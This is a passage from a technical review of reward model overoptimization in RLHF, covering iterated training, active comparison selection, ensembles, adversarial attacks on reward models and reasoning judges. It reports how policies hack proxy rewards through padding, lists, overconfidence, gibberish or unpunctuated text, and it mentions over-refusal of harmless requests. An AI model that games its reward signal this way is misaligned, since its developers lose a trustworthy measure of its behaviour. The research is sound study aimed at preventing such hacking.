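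If $k$ rounds cover a total distance $d$, each covers $d/k$ and adds $(d/k)\big(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k)\big)$ to gold reward. The total is

$$R_k(d)=d\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\big)$$

The slope is zero at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1+\log k$, so the peak is at $k$ times the one-round distance. The peak KL grows as $k^2$, and the peak gold reward as $k$. Three rounds would move a 10-nat peak to 90 nats and triple the gain. The result doesn't depend on the logarithmic formula, because under any one-round law it is best to stop each round at its peak and start another. Best-of-n coefficients would also give $k^2$.

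Much of the benefit would come without a larger budget. At the old peak of 10 nats, three rounds would give 2.1 times the gain of one round, because the extra term $\beta d\log k$, with $k = 3$, is 1.1 times the original peak reward.

Three rounds of equal size use three times as many comparisons. Under the data law, where the budget grows as $\log M$, that would add only $\log 3$, or 1.1 nats, but the iterated formula adds 80. This is consistent with the Gaussian ceiling at the formula's peak, because tripling the reward at nine times the KL is exactly square-root growth. It is not consistent with the limit from data. In the selection model, finding a good response doesn't help to find a better one. The iterated formula assumes that each improved policy is a new starting point, from which the next batch of comparisons is as useful as the first. This is plausible for language, at least for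 a while, because once a policy has learned to answer the question that was asked, annotators can compare its answers on accuracy or clarity.

Both assumptions could fail. Gao and colleagues inferred that distances add by looking at how KL grew within their training runs. If separate rounds changed unrelated aspects of the policy, KL itself would be closer to additive, and three 10-nat rounds would end near 30 nats. Constant coefficients require the reward model to be equally reliable around each new policy. The formula must also be wrong for very short rounds, because for a fixed $d$ it predicts unlimited reward as $k$ grows. Gao and colleagues expected such a limit but didn't know where it was. They also noted that iteration doesn't reduce the errors captured by $\alpha$, such as random noise.

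### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm provided the gold labels, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps against a newly trained proxy. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

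The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original reference policy in every round. Gold reward at a given KL rose from round to round, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL for every method of combining the data, as long as the policy restarted from the reference. The advantage of pooling all the data was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

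Those figures are much larger than 10 nats, but they come from a different policy, prompts and training setup, so they don't show that iteration extended the 2022 limit by a factor of 5 or 20. The comparison between rounds is more informative. The pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, so its advantage may come partly from size. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of constant size from all rounds. Both still did much better than the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without more data per reward model. The experiment has no run with 4,000 comparisons collected entirely from the original policy, so we can't tell how much of the pooled result came from freshness.

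Keeping the old data also helps. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. After training on short answers, it scores longer answers higher, and the policy writes very long ones. If the developer then retrains it only on those, it scores shorter answers higher, and the next policy may write answers that are too short. Training on the old and new data together lets both influence the reward model, although a straight line still can't fit both.

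Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Average scores understated this overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues standardized the proxy and gold scores and used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference between their whole distributions. In every round, this difference grew again at high KL, after the policy had moved beyond the kind of responses in the reward model's training data.

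Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. With a constant-size sample of comparisons, policies that restarted improved in each round. Policies that continued overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. They also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters before and after the previous round. This led to steady improvement, but seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

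These results count against the $k^2$ prediction but don't refute it. The formula describes a policy that continues from round to round, and that method failed. When a policy restarts instead, its distance from the reference resets to zero, and later rounds benefit only from a better reward model. But the formula's best plan stops each round at its peak, while Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps and often went past it. A fairer test would stop each round early, continue from the result, and refit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each time. It would also need more than 1,000 comparisons in the first round, because reward models in the 2022 experiments began to learn only at about 2,000.

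*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why $\beta$ might not stay constant. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy also changes future rewards. The full gradient of the policy's objective is therefore the usual policy gradient plus a steering term for this indirect effect. If the reward model overrates a response, annotators' judgements of it will tend to lower later scores, so the steering term discourages the policy from producing it. Standard training omits this term, so the policy exploits overrated responses, and retraining on them can reinforce the reward model's errors.

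Gauthier and colleagues found that this kind of collapse was particularly likely in small networks when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. Adding an approximate steering term prevented it in simulated environments and in a pipeline with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The derivation assumes that the reward model has a single best setting of its parameters and nearly reaches it between policy updates, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. Still, the work shows that collecting data from the current policy doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

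### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer can also choose comparisons by how much information their labels provide. If a reward model correctly predicts that one response will win 99% of the time, the label carries only 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit when both responses are equally likely to win. But even odds may mean that the responses are equally good, in which case the label is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues describe this as sequential experimental design, in which each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible for its cost. They caution that many methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

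*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches 100 small networks to one reward model to distinguish uncertainty about which response is better from a prediction that both are about equally good. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

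Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. They updated the policy and its reward model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the win rate of a policy trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. They project that a million choices collected with this method would match a billion collected in advance. That projection extends the curve for advance collection to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the comparison.

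Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though their reward models were frequently updated with new preference data. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. The collapse may have been a training instability rather than overoptimization. Asghari and colleagues also report win rates without KL, so we can't tell from their results whether the peak moved.

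Selecting pairs carefully may matter less than collecting them from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of the policy's own responses with pairs chosen by an active method, using an online version of DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did prevent some collapses. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a safety-focused judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points with random pairs and rose by 0.06 with active selection, though the result for random pairs varied widely between seeds.

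The two findings are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different baselines and selection rules. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against data collected in advance, whereas Oh and colleagues compared their method with random pairs from the current policy. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy's answers were most varied, then pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policy already strongly favors one response in such a pair, so the label may teach it little. Asghari and colleagues looked for disagreement about which response would win, and they report a substantial gain even over random pairs from the current policy.

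Neither approach can correct a bad source of labels. When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. The judge labeled fresh responses throughout but kept making the same errors.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out another weakness of random sampling. If the policy gives an excellent response a very low probability, it may never produce that response for anyone to judge. For example, 20,000 comparisons contain at most 40,000 responses, so a kind of answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 4% chance of appearing. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses optimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as good as the existing data allow. The policy then tries them,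 and annotators judge whether they are that good. Optimism is useful only while annotators are still checking the results, because in a finished policy it would favour the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

### Whether adaptive collection escapes the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose all pairs in advance, and leave adaptive collection to future work. But their upper bound still holds when each pair can depend on earlier labels. When a new response enters the data, its reward is independent of all earlier labels. After $M$ comparisons there are at most $2M$ such responses, each no better on average than a random draw, so the same proof gives the same limit, $\log(1+2pM)$.

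Adaptive collection can still get closer to that limit. With 300,000 noiseless comparisons, comparing every pair ranks about 775 responses. A sorting algorithm that chooses each comparison based on the previous ones can rank more than 20,000, because it skips pairs whose order it can already infer. That adds about 3.3 nats to the useful budget. In the selection model, adaptive choice can therefore make the useful budget grow as nearly $\log M$ instead of half of $\log M$, but no faster. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a different kind of guarantee for adaptive comparisons, in which the number of labels depends on the particular problem and not only on the worst case.

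A policy can get past this limit on real responses because their rewards aren't independent. If a few comparisons show that people prefer answers with worked examples, the policy can write thousands of new ones for annotators to compare. The new responses are then better on average than the old ones, which the proof rules out for independent rewards. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this gives anything like $k^2$ growth. The gains found by Wolf and colleagues flattened after three rounds, while Asghari and colleagues project that their advantage over advance collection will keep growing with more data. If the budget from advance collection grows as $\log M$, their measured tenfold saving in data adds 2.3 nats, and the projected thousandfold saving would add 6.9.

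## Scalar reward models built to withstand optimization

Developers can also change how a reward model learns from the comparisons they already have. Researchers have pretrained reward models on new tasks, combined the scores of several models, and trained models on adversarial examples. These changes may move the peak in true reward to a higher KL, or they may only raise true reward at the same KL. Many experiments can't distinguish these outcomes because they compare finished policies instead of tracking true reward as KL grows.

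### Pretraining on differences between policies

A conventional reward model learns about preferences only from labeled comparisons, which are expensive. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, added a pretraining stage called POLAR that needs no human labels. They sampled responses from many different language models. The reward model sees a prompt and a reference response, and learns to score another response from the same language model above a response from a different one. Its loss is

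$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where $a_1$ is the reference, $a_2$ comes from the same model as $a_1$, and $b$ comes from a different model. The method builds on the identity behind DPO, in which a reward determines how the trained policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. A model that already recognizes differences between policies should need fewer labels to learn which differences people care about.

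For fine-tuning, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference answer, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each new response by comparing it with a reference answer.

Dou and colleagues trained reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, used them to train four open language models with PPO, and tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks. Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 47.4 to 56.3. Training with WorldPM-72B, a conventional preference model ten times as large, raised it to only 49.6.

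Part of this advantage comes from the reference answers, which conventional reward models don't receive. Dou and colleagues separated the effect of these answers from that of the new pretraining on another policy, InternLM3-8B, whose average score started at 56.5. A conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the new pretraining as well raised it to 63.2. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained.

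They also trained five smaller reward models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to the validation loss:

$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but the exponent is small. Increasing $N$ tenfold lowers the loss by about 9%, and halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters. A similar law for computation predicts that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 8%.

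These results don't establish that a lower loss extends the useful KL range. The scaling experiments relate size to loss, and the reinforcement learning experiments compare benchmark scores, so neither shows where gold reward peaks. The link between loss and the quality of the final policy is also uneven. The fitted law predicts a loss about 6% lower for a reward model with 7 billion parameters than for one with 1.8 billion. The larger model improved the average score by 3.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy, but by only about 0.6 for the other two policies. The 2022 experiments remain better evidence that larger reward models move the peak, because they measured gold reward along the whole curve.

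### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will usually get lower scores from the others. An ensemble combines the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of several models. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to do this:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

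The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with weight $\gamma$. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question, and $\gamma$ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| Wrong, but fools one model | 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Padded, and fools all three | 4.5, 4, 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.92 |

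The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, and the other two formulas do the reverse. All three rank the padded answer first because the models all give it similarly high scores.

Averaging also reduces random noise, but only the part that differs between models. If every model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean has variance

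$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, optimizing against a reward model whose error varies as much as the true reward takes 20 nats to achieve the gain that a perfect model gives with 10. Averaging five such models with independent errors reduces this to 12 nats. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five takes 16 nats, and adding more models can't bring the figure below 15. Averaging therefore raises true reward at a given KL, but it can't shift the KL at which true reward peaks, because true reward has no peak in this example.

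Coste and colleagues looked for a peak in gold reward using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With worst-case or variance-penalized scores, gold reward did not fall under best-of-n up to $n$ = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, so any peak lay beyond the tested range. Gold reward did fall when the labels were noisy and the ensemble used the mean score. The two conservative scores raised final gold reward above the average for single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it.

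Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy substantially worse. Needing a smaller penalty is a practical benefit, although a KL penalty can prevent a decline just by stopping the policy before it reaches its peak.

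### Errors that ensembles share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained T5 models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one with five more seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined models from different pretraining runs, and others combined models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

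Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt three points higher than another does, which changes both the minimum and the variance of the models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model toward the same zero point.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and gave inflated scores to each other's top choices, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, responses chosen by the mean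 score of five differently pretrained models beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model.

Reinforcement learning took the policies much farther from the reference. A larger T5 model, used as the evaluator, often gave lower rewards at high KL when the policy had trained on a single reward model. This also happened in many runs with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, but with differently pretrained members it happened only for the smallest reward models. This is some evidence that differently pretrained ensembles allow a larger peak KL, but the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When the evaluator was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these data, quality fell as KL grew in more cases.

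The remaining failures came from mistakes that every ensemble member made. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dataset contained lists, but after training on an ensemble, the policy used lists in about half its answers. In summarization, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they copied from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

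Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can take the policy to responses where every model extrapolates in the same wrong direction, so the variance is low even though the scores are wrong.

### Cheaper ensembles and a later test

Running five reward models on every response is expensive. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models and runs the single model that results. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes this as a way to get more reliable scores on unfamiliar responses. It should resemble the mean score if the models' parameters $\theta_i$ are close to their average $\bar\theta$, because each model's score is then approximately

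$$r_{\theta_i}(x,y)\approx r_{\bar\theta}(x,y)+\nabla_\theta r_{\bar\theta}(x,y)\cdot(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

The differences $\theta_i-\bar\theta$ sum to zero, so the average of these scores is approximately the score of the merged model. But the merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between scores for the conservative formulas to use. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that weight averaging had so far been used only on models with the same pretraining, which form less diverse ensembles than models pretrained separately.

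An ensemble also takes less computation if its members share one network and each has its own small set of weights. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which separate low-rank adapters (small matrices that modify a network's layers) prevented more reward hacking than separate output layers did. The adapters presumably let the members differ in how they process a response.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models is a good signal to penalize. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds and compared their disagreement with the score of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses an attacker had chosen to make the models disagree. High disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but penalizing ordinary disagreement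 mostly adds noise.

### Training on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used high disagreement to find mistakes before training the policy. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to attack a reward model $R_1$ with the help of another, $R_2$. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

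Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ makes the second line worse than the first, so the attacker must keep the score from $R_1$ above average while lowering the score from $R_2$. The weight $\lambda$ is larger than 1 so that the attacker looks for responses that $R_2$ scores as bad, not just as less excellent. The success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16% with equal weights, and to zero without the threshold.

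The attacks worked on some of the strongest open reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the attacking response above an ordinary one while the judges considered it worse. In human evaluations, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion one overrated text without punctuation. The attacks barely transferred from one model to another, as one would expect if the errors were specific to each model.

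Ordinary training produced far fewer of these failures. Bukharin and colleagues continued optimizing a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, then applied the human test to its responses. Only 18% to 24% of them counted as successful attacks. In the experiments with a gold model, most responses from policies optimized past their best point were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. A policy therefore may not reach a bad response with a high score within a given KL budget, even if one exists.

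To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attacking response with an ordinary response and labeled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded. Adding more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

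With human preference data, policies trained on reward models repaired by Adv-RM stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps. In the gold-model experiments, the repaired models did at least as well as both kinds of ensemble tested, but the best gold reward improved only slightly.

The delay in steps can't be converted directly into nats. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew with the square of the number of steps, so three times as many steps would mean nine times the KL. But the standard objective in this experiment included a KL penalty, which slows that growth. A ninefold increase in KL is also hard to reconcile with the small increase in gold reward, because under the 2022 reinforcement learning law with a fixed $\alpha$, moving a peak from 10 to 90 nats should double the gain.

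Training the attackers and reward models tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. RRM, an alternative that needs less compute, adds comparisons between a response written for the prompt and a random response to another prompt. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses these comparisons, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM to be a strong baseline, but policies trained with their method were still much more stable. Neither method directly targets a padded answer that addresses the right question and receives too high a score from both reward models.

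### Discarding features that don't predict preferences

*InfoRM* (2024) takes a different approach, limiting what a reward model can remember about a response. An information bottleneck compresses each response $X$ into an internal representation $Z$ that should predict the preference label $Y$ while retaining as little else as possible. In simplified form, training maximizes

$$I(Z;Y)-\eta\,I(Z;X)$$

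where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the compression. A rare phrase that appeared in a few preferred answers by chance takes up space in $Z$ and adds little predictive power, so training should discard it.

Length is harder to remove this way. If annotators choose longer answers more often, length predicts their labels, so the objective favors keeping it. The bottleneck can discard features that are irrelevant to the labels, but it can't identify which of the remaining features people would reject on reflection.

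The compressed representation is also useful for detecting hacking. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found across four language models and 15 datasets that hacked responses appeared as outliers in it. They measured how unusual a response was by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's responses:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

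Here $z$ is the representation of the response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's representations. If those representations are Gaussian, a developer can calculate the distance that only 1% of the reference policy's responses exceed. The developer can then track the share of the trained policy's responses that exceed it and stop training when that share rises.

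Miao and colleagues also penalized this distance during training, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a standard reward model. Unlike a KL penalty, a penalty on this distance can be small for harmless changes of wording and large for a rare trick that uses almost no KL. Using it in place of the KL penalty could therefore let the policy keep improving to a higher KL, if hacks remain outliers as the policy improves. A hack that looks typical in the compressed representation would escape both the detector and the penalty.

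### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often know which bias they want to remove. To remove a length bias, for example, they can subtract a length penalty from the reward, or train a reward model with one output for length and another for the remaining quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimization may then exploit another bias.

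They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps, with four random seeds per setting. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, both confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their initial levels, so the penalty caused the change. Some of the increase in confidence may be a direct result of the penalty, since dropping caveats makes an answer shorter.

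A small Gaussian model shows how optimization could shift between biases. Suppose responses vary in quality, length and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1. Quality is independent of the other two, but longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds up quality, half of length and half of confidence. For the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective at 10 nats, the average changes are:

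| Reward model | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards length and confidence | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Rewards confidence only | +4 | −1 | +2 |

Removing the length bias makes responses shorter but doubles the increase in confidence at the same KL. If unwarranted confidence makes answers worse, true reward falls even though the length bias is gone, and a larger KL budget would lower it further.

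A test set of fixed responses can hide this effect. A common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in such a set and subtracts the estimated effect. The corrected reward has no linear dependence on length in that set, so testing it there always makes the correction look successful. But the optimized policy produces different responses, and on those the reward may depend on length again or depend more on another feature. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it.

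They classified 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, from at least two reference policies, and reporting changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Measuring these at several KL values would also show whether the correction had moved the peak. These tests are still needed with a causal model of preferences, because comparison data alone can't establish which features make an answer good.

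### Editing the features behind a hack

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a policy that has already learned to hack and work back to the reward that explains its behaviour. They train a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's response from a group that also contains four responses from the original policy. If the group is $C_x$ and the trained policy's response is $y^+$, the model learns to maximize

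$$\log\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{\sum_{y\in C_x}e^{R(x,y)}}$$

Like POLAR, this method uses the link between reward and the ratio of two policies' probabilities, and it doesn't require access to the original reward model. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real scores. New policies trained on the reconstructions won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, where 50% would mean the judge had no preference.

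The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward model's last layer is linear, its score is approximately a sum of contributions from those features. Beigi and colleagues flag features that increase the reward and whose average contribution on known hacked responses is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a test of length bias, they flagged 22 features, which corresponded to verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

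Beigi and colleagues then retrained the policy with the flagged contributions removed or turned into penalties. In one experiment, the hacked policy had a gold reward of 3.52, and the policy trained with penalties had a gold reward of 4.38. Proxy reward fell from 5.38 to 4.79, so the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from 1.86 to 0.41, as one would expect if the edit had removed points that the policy hadn't earned. InfoRM, which they tested as a baseline, reached a gold reward of 3.95.

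In a separate experiment, IR³ also reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. These results compare finished policies, so they show better outcomes but not the KL distance at which quality now peaks. The KL penalty during repair keeps the policy close to the hacked version rather than to the original reference. The repaired policy could therefore be as far from the reference as before and still be better, which would mean the harm came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

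The method needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hack, which developers can collect only after they know what to look for. It also repairs a policy after the original training. If the repaired policy learns a new exploit, someone must recognize it and collect new examples.

### What reward models can't learn from the same labels

Ensembles work best against errors that vary randomly between reward models, since one model's error matters less when the others disagree with it. Adversarial training can also correct errors on responses far from the original data, provided that at least one reward model scores the response as bad. Both methods have delayed or prevented a decline in true reward in some experiments. Better pretraining may reduce either kind of error by training the model on a wider range of responses, but POLAR's results don't show which errors it removes.

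A bias shared by every reward model is harder to detect because their scores all agree. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute much of the problem to compression. People care about truth, tone, safety and many other qualities, but the reward model reduces them to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. Five models trained on the same labels may all fail to distinguish the two.

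Fixing a shared bias requires evidence that the original comparisons don't contain. A length penalty gets it from a developer who decided that extra length is worthless, and IR³ gets it from people who labeled hacked responses. Both can correct the bias they target, but neither provides information about the next bias a policy with a larger KL budget might find.

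## Reasoning judges and rubrics as rewards

In addition to preference labels, a language model that judges in words can use what it learned in pretraining, reason about an answer before scoring it, and apply written criteria. Such judges often do better on fixed test sets, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they also withstand more optimization.

### From a written judgement to a reward

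A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with one or two responses and writes a verdict, such as "A", or a score, such as 7. A reasoning judge writes an analysis first, while an answer-only judge writes the verdict or score immediately.

Developers then convert the text into a training signal. In online DPO, the policy writes two new responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss shifts probability toward the winner. A judge's choice can depend on the order in which it reads the responses, so Raychev and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and discarded pairs for which the judge chose a different response each time.

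Scores on a coarse scale produce many ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made their 0-to-9 scale finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO can also use a pairwise judge, with each response rewarded by the share of the group's other responses that it beats. With eight responses per prompt, this takes at least 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and their training took about six times as long.

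### Better judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested answer-only and reasoning judges on creative writing. Their gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, relabeled about 22,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and they trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its choices. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the answer-only judges to predict the gold evaluator's choice, and GRPO to reward the reasoning judges for reaching the same choice.

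The researchers then used each judge to train a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO for about 460 steps. The gold evaluator compared the policies' stories every 10 steps, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size when the stories came from people. But the answer-only judges trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

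| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peaks were 1719 for the answer-only judge and 1451 for the reasoning judge. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, they were 1549 and 1507. The smallest policy was the exception, peaking at 1013 with the answer-only judge and 1048 with the reasoning judge.

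The ratings of policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In a separate set of ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Meanwhile, its rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, and this divergence is the usual sign of overoptimization.

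Larger policies reached this point sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when training ended. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, although the largest also had the highest peak. The 2022 experiment found only a weak effect of policy size, but it compared peaks by KL rather than by training step. The results may differ because KL increases more per step in larger policies.

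Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. In a fit to the 16 combinations of policy, judge and format, each doubling of the judge added 136 Elo points in answer-only runs, and each doubling of the policy added 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit describes these runs, but with six coefficients for 16 combinations, it is weak evidence about larger models.

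The study doesn't establish a KL budget for either kind of judge. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, lowering the weight on the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. The recorded KL rose from 0.06 to 0.89. But the surviving records contain smoothed values and some negative entries, so Raychev and colleagues decline to derive a safe distance from them.

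### How far to trust the reversal

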